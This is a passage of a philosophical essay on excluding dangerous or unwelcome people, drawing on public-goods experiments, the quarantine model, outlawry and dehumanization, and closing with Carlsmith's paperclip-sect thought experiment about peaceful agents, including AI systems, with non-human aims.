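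Ada is harder to deter because she may pay to do harm. Suppose the man next door is one of the other players. With ten rounds left, defecting at once would cost her 96 tokens and cost him 8, so it would be worth it only if she valued each token he lost at more than 12 of her own. With three rounds left, it would cost her only 12 tokens, and that threshold would fall to 1.5. If the threat of expulsion fails, expelling her still protects him within the game, because the remaining three go back to earning 32 each, but it doesn't stop her from spending her 20 tokens a round on loudspeakers.

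Ada and Ben would both do best to wait until the last round to defect. Nobody can expel them after it, so Ben could gain 12 tokens safely, and Ada could gain 12 and also hurt her neighbour. If all the players expect this, they have little to lose by defecting in the round before, and cooperation may break down round by round, starting from the last. Cooperation is more stable when nobody knows which round is the last. Players then do better by contributing, as long as the chance of another round is always more than one half. A cooperative usually meets this condition, except with a tenant who is about to move out.

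Permanent expulsion is also harsher than it needs to be. Defecting gains a player 12 tokens and each round of exclusion costs him 12, so excluding him for two rounds makes defection unprofitable if the others always catch him. If they catch him only half the time, they need to exclude him for more than two rounds. A permanent penalty is especially bad for people who make mistakes. If an honest player has a 5% chance of forgetting to contribute in each round, she has about a 40% chance of being expelled by the end of ten rounds.

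### Experiments with expulsion

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested permanent expulsion on 128 students at Brown University. The students played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. In each period, everyone received 10 experimental dollars to keep or put in a shared pot, and every dollar in the pot paid 0.20 to each group member. Each student would earn 32 experimental dollars a period if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

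After every period but the last, the students saw what each person had contributed, identified only by a letter, and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game, with only 5 experimental dollars a period. Each student who voted for a successful expulsion paid about one real cent.

Half the students first played a version without expulsion. Their contributions began at 67% of what they had, fell to 31% by the third period and ended at 8%. When the same students played with expulsion, they began at 83% and reached about 98% by the twelfth period. The other half played with expulsion twice, and from the tenth period to the thirteenth of their second game, everyone still in the main group contributed everything they had.

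The groups achieved this with few expulsions. Groups of 16 students who had first played without the threat expelled an average of 4.5 members, while those who played with it twice expelled an average of 2.25 the first time and 1.25 the second. Students who received some votes, but too few to expel them, usually contributed more in the next period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that although the expelled students earned far less than the others, average earnings with them included were still higher than in the version without expulsion.

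In the last period, when nobody could be expelled, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the constant threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. Voting to expel may also have appealed to the wrong people, since students who contributed less tended to cast more votes against low contributors.

The votes were not purely protective either. Most of the people expelled had contributed to the pot in the period when the group voted them out, giving just over 6 of their 10 experimental dollars on average. Expelling such a person cost each remaining member about 1.20 experimental dollars a period, if the person would have gone on contributing as much. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had designed the game so that voting to expel would never be rational if all players cared only about their own earnings and knew this about one another. At least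 some students probably voted to expel because free riders annoyed them, or because they expected others to feel that way.

A shorter exclusion can also work. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), 216 people played three versions of a game in groups of four, with new partners every round. In the basic version, each player received 10 points a round, and the computer doubled whatever the group contributed and shared it equally. In the gossip version, each player could also send a note about one current partner to that person's next partners. In the third version, the people who received the notes could also vote to exclude one player for a single round, and two votes were enough.

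Over six rounds, a player could contribute up to 60 points. The average was 17.5 in the basic version, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion, even though Feinberg and colleagues counted excluded players as contributing nothing. Contributions fell from round to round in the first two versions and rose in the third. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because it left fewer people to contribute and the computer multiplied a three-person pot by only 1.5. Average individual earnings with exclusion did not exceed those in the other versions until the fifth round.

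Players who came back after an exclusion gave 2.86 points more than they had before it, while players who were never excluded gave 0.26 more over the same period. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of exclusion, since people who had given very little had more room to improve. Still, many of them improved and their groups took them back, which permanent expulsion would have prevented.

Exclusion was easier to use well in both experiments than it is in a building. The players had accurate information about contributions or could get it from witnesses, they risked only small amounts of money, and nobody had to find another home. They also judged only conduct, because they saw each other as letters on a screen, with no personal traits to judge. The members could do the same by voting on what Ada and Ben did, without judging their humanity.

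### The quarantine model

When someone is dangerous wherever he goes, avoiding him or expelling him only moves the danger elsewhere. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have proposed a way to justify confining such people without blaming them. Both are sceptics about free will, who think that nobody deserves to suffer just for having done wrong. Caruso (2018), in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out the argument as follows:

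1. Criminals do not deserve blame or punishment in this basic sense.
2. Many people who carry dangerous diseases are not responsible for having caught them.
3. We may sometimes quarantine these carriers anyway, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, we may sometimes detain a dangerous criminal even if he is not responsible for his crimes.

Someone who believes in free will can accept the conclusion if Ben is incapable, because it requires only that *he* isn't responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong would confine psychopaths securely without punishing them. He says this would protect guards and other prisoners, and might let courts shorten the sentences of less dangerous offenders.

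The comparison with disease also limits what officials may do. They may restrict only people who pose a real danger, since nobody may quarantine a healthy traveller. They must use the least restrictive measure that gives adequate protection, so a minor danger might justify monitoring but not detention. They must try to rehabilitate the people they detain, as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine. If rehabilitation fails and someone must stay confined, they may not make his life more miserable than safety requires. Caruso thinks this would rule out the most common kinds of prison in the United States. He also thinks governments must reduce the causes of crime, such as poverty and abuse, because quarantine is needed only when prevention has failed.

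On these terms, the members would have to try the lock before they tried to evict Ben. If they had to confine him, they would owe him good food, visitors and something to do, because he would be giving up his freedom for their safety.

Critics complain that the model would let officials confine too many people, including some who have committed no crime. Pereboom and Caruso reply that monitoring is often enough, and that the right to liberty and the unreliability of predictions are strong reasons for caution. But they accept, as most people probably would, that detention before any crime could be justified if someone was about to do something terrible and nothing else would stop him.

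Lavazza, Levin and Farina (2023) raise the problem of prediction in *The Quarantine Model and its Limits*. Doctors can often test for an infection or wait out the incubation period, but nobody can say when a violent man will stop being violent. They borrow an example of 400 violent offenders who have served their sentences and have a 75% chance of reoffending. If the state keeps all 400 in detention, it holds about 100 people who would have harmed nobody. Such errors are even more common when the trait is rare, as the base rates for psychopathy showed.

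A judge who passes a fixed sentence for a past crime can also make mistakes, but doesn't have to predict anything, and the prisoner knows when he will get out. Caruso would require the state to prove at regular intervals that someone is still dangerous. This is a good rule, but Lavazza and colleagues point out that parole boards already struggle to judge how dangerous someone is. The state could easily meet Caruso's requirement if it only had to show that someone might do something terrible, because almost any extra year of detention can seem justified if it might prevent a murder.

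Another problem for the model is people who do one terrible thing and are then no danger to anyone. Suppose Ada poisons the only person she hated, and so is no longer dangerous. If protection is the only reason to confine people, nobody has a reason to confine her, and anyone else with a single enemy will notice that they could kill without being confined. Pereboom has conceded that fines and short prison terms might sometimes be justified to deter others. This helps a little, but a short prison term seems too light a response to murder. Caruso rejects even fines and short terms, and accepts only the deterrence that comes as a side effect of confining dangerous people.

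Another objection, based on respect, comes from retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. They say that desert protects people by limiting how harshly the state may treat them. Caruso replies that belief in desert seems to make people harsher. The United States, where that belief is strong, imprisoned more than 700 people per 100,000 in the early 2010s, compared with about 70 in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. He also cites an experiment in which participants chose a sentence for a killer who had already been rehabilitated. Those who had just read a passage denying free will recommended about five years, and the others about ten. The experiment is better evidence about retributive feeling, but it doesn't show that officials who reject desert would release a man who still frightened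 them.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky doubts that Pereboom and Caruso can explain why the state may not confine harmless people when doing so would be useful, since they deny that anyone deserves punishment more than anyone else. Their answer, that a right of self-defence applies only against people who pose a threat, is a good one. It rules out confining people whom officials know to be harmless, but gives less protection to people whom officials wrongly believe to be dangerous.

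### Britain's programme for dangerous people with personality disorders

In 1999, after several widely reported killings, the British government proposed a form of detention close to quarantine for people it called "dangerous and severely personality disordered". According to O'Loughlin (2019), in *De-constructing Risk, Therapeutic Needs and the Dangerous Personality Disordered Subject*, officials invented this category, which was neither a diagnosis nor a legal term. Under the more radical of two plans, a court could have detained such people for as long as they were dangerous, even if they had no criminal conviction and no treatment could help them. Psychiatrists, lawyers and civil liberties groups opposed this plan, and the government quietly dropped it.

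Starting in 2001, the government set up special treatment units in prisons and secure hospitals in England. To be admitted, a person had to have a severe personality disorder linked to their risk of offending and be more likely than not to commit an offence causing serious harm from which the victim would struggle to recover. Even if the assessors judged every risk correctly, that standard would have admitted some people with a 49% chance of never committing such an offence.

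In June 2009 the high-security units held 226 men and 12 women. The whole programme cost about £69 million a year, and the government had also spent £128 million on buildings and other capital.

It is hard to say how much the public benefited from this. Men's scores on a scale of violence risk fell slightly in the units, but the evaluation had no control group, so nobody could tell whether the treatment had caused the drop.

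*Costs and outcomes of an intervention programme for offenders with personality disorders* (Barrett and Byford, 2012) used a mathematical model to estimate the programme's long-term effects. The model assumed that 3% of released offenders would be reconvicted of a serious offence each year after the programme, compared with 5% after ordinary detention. Over 25 years, the estimated cost per offender was £927,048 for the programme and £485,208 for ordinary detention. The expected number of serious offences per offender fell from 0.246 to 0.048, so preventing one serious offence cost about £2.24 million. That figure would have been about £750,000 in the cheapest prison unit and about £3.5 million in the most expensive hospital.

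These results depend heavily on the assumed reconviction rates, which came from studies of other groups, not from following people who left the units. Treatment also accounts for less of the modelled fall in offences than it first seems to. It cut the assumed yearly rate from 5% to 3%, a reduction of 40%, but expected offences fell by about 80%. Much of the difference must come from longer imprisonment, because Barrett and Byford assumed that people in the programme would spend 14 to 25 years in prison and the others would spend 11.

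From 2011 the government replaced the programme with a broader one, the Offender Personality Disorder Pathway. O'Loughlin reports that about 20,000 men were expected to be eligible, ten times as many as before, and that they needed only to be "likely" to have a severe disorder. Officials valued the old units partly because they had managed violent and self-harming prisoners more cheaply than the alternatives. Without those units, officials expected to put more prisoners in closely supervised units that cost £60,000 more per person each year. Saving money may be a sensible reason to keep the units, but it has more to do with running prisons than with protecting the public.

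The treatment could also affect a prisoner's chance of release. In a 2009 case, the High Court thought that completing the programme was in a prisoner's own interests, because he was unlikely to progress towards release without it. He therefore had to finish the treatment to show that he was safer, although nobody had shown that it would make him so. Pereboom and Caruso would want the state to bear the burden of proof.

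### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Officials can also protect the public by controlling which jobs a dangerous person gets. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that keeping malevolent people from power should be a priority. By "malevolent" they mean people with very high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). The term covers both people who enjoy doing harm and people who don't care whether they do.

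They argue that such people often seek power, that some of their traits may help them get it, and that they can do enormous harm once they have it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They also worry that future technology, including advanced AI, could let such a ruler stay in power permanently.

The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability and extremist ideologies may explain much of what happened under these men, and that historians may look harder for a cruel personality in a leader who killed millions. They reply that autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew did much less harm, which suggests that a leader's character matters where little else restrains him. That is plausible, but a handful of rulers chosen with hindsight can't show how much character matters.

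Malevolent people are also hard to identify. The most dangerous ones may have enough self-control to avoid ever seeing a psychiatrist or a judge, and they can easily lie on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann would like researchers to develop tests that people cannot fake, perhaps using former colleagues' reports or brain scans. But a malevolent person may have charmed those colleagues, and brain scans cannot yet detect malevolence reliably. Althaus and Baumann compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators question former spouses, friends and neighbours. Most people would accept that for someone who will handle military secrets but find it intolerable for a job at a bakery.

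Althaus and Baumann recognise that tests would misclassify some people and that a government could use them to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Government misuse is the worse danger, because the governments most likely to misuse a test are those whose leaders most need testing. They also think it plausible that many promising political safeguards, such as democracy and the separation of powers, are already in place. These safeguards limit even a bad leader whom nobody has recognised.

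Barring someone from office needs much less justification than isolating him. Nobody has a right to be treasurer, and a member who loses the election keeps his home, his friends and his place at supper. Isolation takes away things almost everyone needs and affects every part of a person's life. Office also gives its holder extra power, so someone refused it is still as free as most other people.

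The standard of proof can therefore be lower too. "More likely than not" was enough to keep Ben from the treasurer's post, and the standard could be much lower for an office that controls an army. If wrongly rejecting a good candidate is only a tenth as bad as wrongly appointing a malevolent one, a 9% chance that the candidate is malevolent is enough to prefer someone else, though it would be far too low to justify locking him up.

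This argument works best when people are choosing among several candidates and nobody has to announce why one of them lost. Someone publicly found to be a psychopath could lose his friends and his job as well as the post. A law that disqualified everyone who failed a test would also take the choice away from voters and give great power to whoever designed the test.

The office matters too. Ada might be an honest treasurer, but the members shouldn't let her decide whose heating gets repaired first, because she would make the man next door wait until spring. Cy pays his charges early and might keep excellent accounts if he were willing to leave his jars. Whoever gets the job, the members could require two signatures on every payment, which would protect the money even if they had misjudged all three.

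## How far exclusion may go, from isolation to outlawry

Suppose the members go much further than keeping Ada out of office and isolate her, resolving that nobody in the building will speak to her. They might go further still and take away her protection, as far as a cooperative can, by announcing that they won't help her or give evidence if anyone robs or hits her.

### What being left out does to people

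Psychologists have studied the first few minutes of isolation with Cyberball, an online game of catch. Participants think the other two or three players are people, but a program controls them. Some participants get a fair share of the throws, while others get the ball once or twice at the start and never again, without being told why. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, the psychologist Kipling Williams describes an early study of 1,486 people from 62 countries. After a few minutes of exclusion, players were sad and angry, and they reported unusually low self-esteem and little sense of belonging, control or meaning in their lives.

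*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants in total. On each study's first measure, excluded players did worse than included players by an average of 1.36 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 91% of included players did better than the average excluded player. By the last measure, usually taken about five minutes later, the gap had shrunk to 0.76 standard deviations and that share had fallen to 78%.

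These effects are large for a game with strangers, but they varied greatly between studies. The average participant was about 20 years old, and only about 3% of the studies came from Asia. Running the experiment for months would be unethical, and nobody has done it. So the results show that exclusion hurts quickly, but not how a winter of silence would affect Ada.

Exclusion hurts even when it should not matter. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro and colleagues (2004) convinced players that they were playing against a computer, and being left out still affected them about as much as being left out by people. *Excluded by Robots* (2021) cites similar findings from players who knew that the others were computer-generated characters. Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007) told some players that the others supported the Ku Klux Klan, and being left out still hurt. Ada may therefore suffer from the silence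 of people she despises. But her pain would not show that they had wronged her, since being left out by a simple ball-tossing program also hurts, and the program can't wrong anyone.

Excluding someone can also be unpleasant. In a 2013 experiment, Legate and colleagues told some players not to throw the ball to one of the others. Those who complied were in a worse mood afterward than players told to include everyone, apparently because they felt less free and less connected to other people. They had no quarrel with the person they left out, so they resemble the members who shun Ada under pressure more than the man next door, who might enjoy it.

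Ben's reaction is harder to predict. *Social exclusion evokes different psychophysiological responses* (2024) reports that bodily reactions to exclusion differ between people high in two aspects of psychopathy, "fearless dominance" and "self-centered impulsivity". It also cites evidence that people with secondary psychopathic traits, unlike those with primary ones, often report shame, guilt and hostility. The members therefore can't assume that silence won't hurt Ben. If it doesn't hurt him, it is unlikely to improve his behaviour either.

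Evidence about longer isolation comes mainly from prisons. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, describes prisoners in long solitary confinement who became despondent, forgot things they had known well, hallucinated or injured themselves. About 140 American naval aviators held captive in Vietnam reported in a military study that isolation was as agonising as any physical abuse. Brownlee acknowledges that other features of prison probably caused some of the harm, but the accounts agree closely about the effects of solitude.

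### Whether wrongdoers keep a right to company

Brownlee uses this evidence to argue that everyone has a right against social deprivation, by which she means a lasting lack of access to minimally supportive contact with other people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have a right to the conditions necessary for a minimally decent life, including a real chance to exercise their other rights.
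2. Adequate contact with other people is one of those conditions, because long isolation damages people's ability to think, look after themselves and deal with others.
3. So human beings have a right against social deprivation.
4. People do not lose this right by behaving badly.
5. So wrongdoers have it too.

The second line of argument is strongest for children, who may never learn to speak properly if nobody talks to them. Some adults do well alone, but Brownlee's claim is about access to company, so a monk who chooses solitude is no counterexample. She is more doubtful that people who withdraw from a hostile place have chosen solitude freely. If Cy stopped coming to supper because the others sneered at his jars, his solitude would not be entirely his own choice. Brownlee says that brutal company does not satisfy the right. She compares locking up a prisoner with a deranged cellmate to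 giving a starving person contaminated water.

The fourth line needs the most support. Brownlee notes that a murderer keeps the right to a fair trial and the right not to be tortured. This shows that people keep some rights after behaving badly, but not that a right to company is one of them. She also argues that a wrongdoer still needs company and may need it more, since other people can help her understand what she did. But a prisoner also still has an interest in going where he likes, and most people think a court may override it.

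Her best argument is that isolation threatens every other right. A judge who sends a man to prison means to take away only his liberty, but solitary confinement may also leave him unable to think clearly enough to follow his own appeal. This is a powerful objection to isolating anyone whose other rights we intend to respect, though it wouldn't persuade someone who wanted to remove all of a person's rights at once.

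Brownlee accepts that people may suspend normal relations with a wrongdoer. She thinks the remaining contact should concentrate on putting things right and never fall below the minimum. This fits Scanlon's view that we owe wrongdoers some things unconditionally.

Couto's *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships* quotes Brownlee's later definition, which sets a modest minimum by protecting "minimally adequate opportunities for non-threatening, decent or supportive social interaction". If Ada's neighbours stop speaking to her but she has colleagues and a sister across town, their silence may be cruel without depriving her of these opportunities. If she is bedridden and sees only her neighbours, their silence probably would deprive her of them.

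### When everyone refuses

Even a modest right to company seems to require somebody to provide it. *What is Freedom of Association, and What is its Denial?* (2008) describes freedom of association as including the liberty to refuse or end relationships, unless people have bound themselves to continue them. If each of the other twenty-nine members has this liberty, it is hard to see how they could wrong Ada just by using it.

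Brownlee (2014), in *Freedom of Association*, replies that whether we may refuse company depends on what others do. She cites the 33 miners trapped underground in Chile for 69 days in 2010, who had to cooperate whether or not they liked one another. She also imagines a grumpy retired man whose young neighbour follows him around because the boy's parents are always at work. On her view, the man has some duty to put up with the boy, though he never agreed to do so. In general, she thinks we must associate with someone who has a special claim on us, or whose basic needs nobody else can meet.

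On this view, each member may refuse to talk to Ada as long as somebody else will. Many shared duties work the same way. Any member may decline to look after the key to the boiler room, but if they all decline and the pipes freeze, they can't defend themselves by saying each was free to refuse.

The members could all stop talking to Ada without planning to. Suppose each of the twenty-nine independently has a 90% chance of avoiding her on a given day. The chance that they all avoid her is only about 5%, but it rises to 23% if each has a 95% chance and to 75% if each has a 99% chance. A small change in how many people find her unbearable can therefore make a large difference to how often she talks to anyone. A member who has avoided her for months may not notice that everyone else now does too.

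Members who vote to shun Ada, unlike those who each decide to avoid her, can't claim they expected others to keep her company. If they also stop speaking to her old friend because he still has tea with her, they are penalising him for choosing whom he spends time with. Freedom of association protects a member who avoids Ada, but it is a reason against organising everyone else to avoid her.

Brownlee (2015), in *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability*, argues that universal shunning also harms the shunners. If everyone shuns a woman called Jo, they lose whatever she would have contributed, she may become more dangerous, and she will need more help. They may also grow used to leaving people alone with their troubles. All this is plausible, but Jo would have the same complaint even if the others were happier without her, because she would have lost just as much.

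Valentini, in *What’s Wrong with Being Lonely?*, doubts that someone in Ada's position has a right to friends. She imagines Gertraud, who has a good job and full legal rights but turned unbearable at 25. Gertraud complains endlessly, bullies people and spreads vicious rumours, so everyone keeps contact with her to a minimum. Valentini thinks befriending her would be an act of beneficence that nobody owes her. Anyone she approached could ask "Why me?" and point to the butcher or another neighbour. Valentini also thinks the state should not force people to be Gertraud's friends. That would be illiberal, and officials would insult Gertraud by certifying that she needed such help. It would also usually fail, since someone who is kind to her only to avoid a fine is not her friend.

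Valentini contrasts her with a lovely Gertraud, whom everyone avoids because of her ethnic origin. People who would otherwise have befriended this Gertraud do wrong her, because her origin has no bearing on whether she would be a good friend. But Valentini thinks the state should not enforce her claim.

Valentini is right about friendship, but Brownlee originally argued for much less. Couto notes this difference, then defends a more ambitious right to opportunities for close relationships. Even that right would not oblige any particular person to befriend the grumpy Gertraud. It would require things such as enough leisure time, mental health care and schools that teach children to get on with others, and she might still end up alone.

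"Why me?" is also easier to answer when the burden is small and people can share it. If Ada were bedridden and the twenty-nine members took turns, with one of them spending half an hour with her each day, each would visit about once a month. The man next door could reasonably ask them to leave him out. The question is easier still to answer in a prison, because the officials who lock someone up are themselves preventing him from finding company elsewhere.

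### Losing protection by attacking others

Ada can still call the police if someone hits her, however lonely she becomes. Total exclusion would take this away, and its defenders have to explain how anyone could lose such a basic claim to protection.

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that reason forbids us to harm one another's lives, liberty or possessions, even where no government exists. In his view, someone who attacks others shows that he lives by force instead of reason, so nobody can be safe in his company. Locke concluded that such men "may be treated as beasts of prey", and that people may kill them for the same reason they may kill a wolf or a lion.

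Murphy compared psychopaths with animals because of what psychopaths cannot do, but Locke's aggressor loses his protection through his conduct. Locke's argument then becomes one about character, because he takes an attack to show what rule the attacker lives by. An attack is usually too little evidence for that. A man who stabs his brother in a quarrel over a will may keep every promise he makes to his customers. Ada attacks one person's peace and property but reasons perfectly well with everyone else.

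Locke's rules for dealing with aggressors are more careful than his comparison of them to wolves. He said punishment should be proportionate and aim at reparation and restraint. He allowed a traveller to kill a highway robber who attacks him for his coat, because the law can't arrive in time. But if a thief has already stolen everything the traveller owns, the traveller has to go to court and may not hurt him. Locke also denied that a man's violence forfeits his children's lives. These rules make sense only if the aggressor is still a person, since we can't sue a wolf or expect it to repent.

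Locke did not always keep to his own limits. He thought that an aggressor captured in a just war had forfeited his life, so his captor could spare him and keep him as a slave. This reasoning can make any treatment short of death look like a favour.

Many philosophers accept a narrower idea of forfeiture, in which a wrongdoer loses only particular rights for a particular period. If a man is strangling you, he has no complaint when you hit him. But if the blow knocks him out, you may not go on hitting him, because he is no longer a threat. He also never lost his claim to keep his house, or to have a doctor treat his head. When a court punishes him later, he may lose his liberty, but only for some years. Ada may likewise lose the right to use the shared balcony because of the bleach, but it would take a separate argument to show that strangers may rob her.

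### Losing protection because a court says so

Medieval English courts outlawed people mainly for failing to appear, after the accused had ignored the summons at a series of county courts, usually five. The Crown took an outlaw's goods, and anyone who sheltered him committed a crime. In early times anyone could lawfully kill him, and lawyers said he bore "the wolf's head". Judges later restricted this, and by the 1760s, when William Blackstone described the old rule as inhuman, deliberately killing an outlaw was murder unless it happened during an attempt to arrest him.

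An outlaw lost the law's protection because other people decided to withdraw it, and they did so because he was absent, without establishing that he was guilty of the original charge. An innocent man who fled because his accuser was the sheriff's cousin could become an outlaw, while a murderer who turned up for trial kept the law's protection until the verdict. Outlawry was one of the few ways to put pressure on a fugitive in a country without a police force. The best defence of it is that a man who refuses to answer to the law can't fairly demand its help, but this supports arresting him much better than letting anyone kill him.

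Courts first outlawed people accused of serious crimes, but later used a milder form of outlawry against people who ignored lawsuits over debts. Officials with a powerful way to make people obey tend to find new uses for it.

Total exclusion can also remove an outlaw's reasons to behave well. Suppose a robber has a 60% chance of being caught if he leaves a witness alive, but only a 30% chance if he kills her. If robbery carries 5 years in prison and murder 20, he can expect an average of 3 years if he spares her and 6 if he kills her, so he has a selfish reason to let her live. If he would be killed when caught for either crime, killing her halves his risk of death. An outlaw also lacks the reason players had to cooperate in the public-goods game, which was that they had future rounds to lose.

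Medieval Icelanders partly avoided this problem with a lesser form of outlawry, under which an offender spent three years abroad and could then come home. The prospect of returning gave him a reason to keep the peace in the meantime.

### Losing protection by being unreliable

The German legal theorist Günther Jakobs described a modern counterpart to outlawry, which he called *Feindstrafrecht*, or "criminal law for enemies". He introduced the term in 1985, and in 2004 he argued that states may sometimes need such a law. In his view, the state treats people as persons by relying on them to obey the law in general. An ordinary thief, or even a murderer, has broken a rule but is still a citizen, and the state punishes him to show him and everyone else that the rule still stands. But the state can rely on people only if they give some real assurance that they will obey, and a committed terrorist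 gives none.

Jakobs concluded that such a man can't expect the state to treat him as a person, and that the state must not do so because it would violate other people's right to security. Under a law for enemies, courts can punish preparations long before any harm occurs, detain people to prevent future crimes, and give suspects fewer procedural rights. Jakobs thought liberal states already had many such laws. He argued that keeping them openly separate would stop them from contaminating the law for everyone else.

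Jakobs used "person" to mean someone with a certain standing in law. He was not claiming that a terrorist's pain doesn't matter. He also thought that the state should use restraint where it can, partly so that peace remains possible later. But if the state gives or withholds this standing, officials can't justify withholding it from a terrorist by saying that he is not a person. They need another reason, and Jakobs offers the danger that the terrorist poses.

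Danger can justify confining someone, but it does not require denying his standing. Under the quarantine model, officials may confine a dangerous man only on strict conditions, because they still have obligations to him. Denying his standing adds no security and only makes it easier to drop those conditions.

Jakobs's test for an enemy is whether he will obey the law in future. That is a question about his character, and officials have to predict the answer, even if Jakobs might say that the enemy excludes himself by his conduct. A suspect may also be unable to give the assurance they want, since anyone can make a promise and a prisoner has few chances to show that he would keep it.

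The category of enemy is also easy to stretch. Jakobs's examples included terrorism, organised crime, sexual offences and some economic crime. Ben has not assured the members that he'll respect anyone's property, so a committee that favoured the theory could treat a box of insulin as grounds for calling him an enemy.

### Refusing to share the earth with someone

The political theorist Hannah Arendt reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jewish people to Nazi death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote the speech she thought his judges should have dared to make. In it, the judges tell Eichmann that he carried out a policy of not sharing the earth with the Jewish people and several other nations, as though he had any right to decide who should inhabit the world. They conclude that nobody can be expected to want to share the earth with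 him, and that this is the only reason he must hang.

Arendt based this judgment on what Eichmann did. Her imagined judges tell him that they are not concerned with his motives, which may not have been criminal. This matters because she found him shallow and thoughtless rather than full of hatred, so he was closer to Ben than to Ada. She also did not treat him as a beast. The judges speak to him directly and give him their reasons, after a trial in which he could answer the charges, and only the state could carry out the sentence, whereas an outlaw had none of these protections.

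Arendt's conclusion that Eichmann had to die is stronger than her argument supports. If nobody can be expected to want to live with him, then nobody has to be his friend or neighbour, but a prison would also have kept him away from other people. Other people's unwillingness to live with him can't be the grounds for condemning him either. Many Germans had not wanted to share a country with their Jewish neighbours, and that did not justify harming those neighbours.

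A critic might add that the speech repeats Eichmann's offence, because it also denies someone the right to inhabit the earth. Arendt could reply that he helped kill people because of the group they were born into, whereas the court judged him for what he had done. This explains why he deserved a severe punishment when his victims had deserved none, but not why the punishment had to be death.

### How a community can stop treating someone as human

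Locke's aggressor, the outlaw and Jakobs's enemy all supposedly lose a standing that other people keep. *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (Killmister, 2024) helps explain what they can lose. Killmister distinguishes a wall, which physically stops people from crossing, from a boundary, which stops them only because they accept that they may not cross it. Membership of the social category "human" also depends on acceptance. For example, people who accept someone as a member give him a name and mark his death.

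People can openly declare that some group is not human, but more often they gradually weaken certain people's status as human by failing to treat them as such. Killmister compares this with money. If enough shops refused one-dollar bills, the bills would eventually stop being money, even if nobody had announced a change. A single refusal would not be enough, just as a single violation of a person's rights does not expel him from the category of human.

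One of Killmister's examples is the United States government's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The Bush administration argued in court that they had no human rights at all. Other examples involve no hostility. Staff in some care homes called residents "Os" if their mouths hung open and "Qs" if their tongues hung out. A junior doctor advised a colleague to think of a patient with advanced dementia as a plant that needed watering. She argues that such neglect can gradually change how a whole community sees old people, even if nobody wishes them ill.

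On this account, other people's decisions and habits really can take away someone's social standing. But Killmister says that losing it leaves intact whatever features support the person's other moral claims. A court could declare a man outside the law, and his neighbours could all believe it, but he could still feel pain and still had a life to lose. The declaration changed what would happen to his killer without making it right to kill him.

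Killmister's account is less helpful for ranking these practices. She counts every violation of human rights as dehumanizing, so the word covers a wrongful arrest as well as outlawry. And because she defines dehumanization by its effect on how a community recognises people, it can be hard to tell whether an insult or act of neglect has contributed to it. But she says the effect of such an act depends on how vulnerable the target is, how central the violated norm is, and above all how much power the people responsible have. For example, an official who says that a prisoner has no rights can do far more damage than a neighbour who says the same thing.

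The account also helps explain why such labels spread. Each time people accept that somebody doesn't count, they weaken the rule that everybody does, and the next exception is easier to justify. The members of the cooperative could make Ben an exception without ever voting on it. They might ignore a stranger who shoves him in the street, then shrug when someone breaks into his flat, and after a year they might all take it for granted that nobody helps Ben.

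Killmister notes that people can help maintain a norm by objecting forcefully when someone violates it. So if a stranger attacks Ben, a member who can't stand Ben should still call the police and give evidence, and can then go back to avoiding him.

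## Peaceful agents with non-human aims, including aliens and AI systems

Cy is no danger to anyone in the cooperative. The only complaint against him is that his life's work is pointless, and the members can easily leave him alone while he is one man with some jars. It would be less obvious what they should do if people like him were about to own the whole city.

### The people who like paperclips

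Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a sect that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of them in garages and back gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible.)

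Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks liberal societies already know how to treat peaceful agents with non-human aims. People in these societies collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television drunk, and nobody may stop them merely because they could be doing something better. "Meddling preference" is his term for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs. People may fill their own garages with paperclips because this harms no one, but privacy does not entitle them to torture a child in their living rooms.

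The same reasoning protects Cy in his flat, but not entirely in the cellar, which belongs to everyone. If his jars leave no room for bicycles, the members may ask him to move some of them. They would have to ask the same of a member who stored wine there, even if they liked wine.

Carlsmith then imagines a more powerful version of the sect, whose members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than other people. Everyone who deals with them becomes richer and healthier, but the sect gradually acquires most of the capital and influence, always through voluntary and well-informed transactions. If the sect starts with 1% of a country's wealth, and the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's rises by 10% a year, it will own about half the country's wealth after 48 years and about 91% after 72, even if nobody else has become poorer.

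Carlsmith also stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. Other people keep plenty of secure space for whatever they enjoy, but most of the future's resources, including distant galaxies, become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks it would be a "catastrophic waste of potential" if a sect put distant galaxies to uses we find worthless, but very different from a massacre. Agents who kill people, steal from them or overthrow their government violate boundaries, and their victims may use force in self-defence. Agents who merely put unclaimed resources to uses we find worthless are competitors. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so Carlsmith compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. Other people may try to win that race, but if they attack the sect to win it, they become the aggressors.

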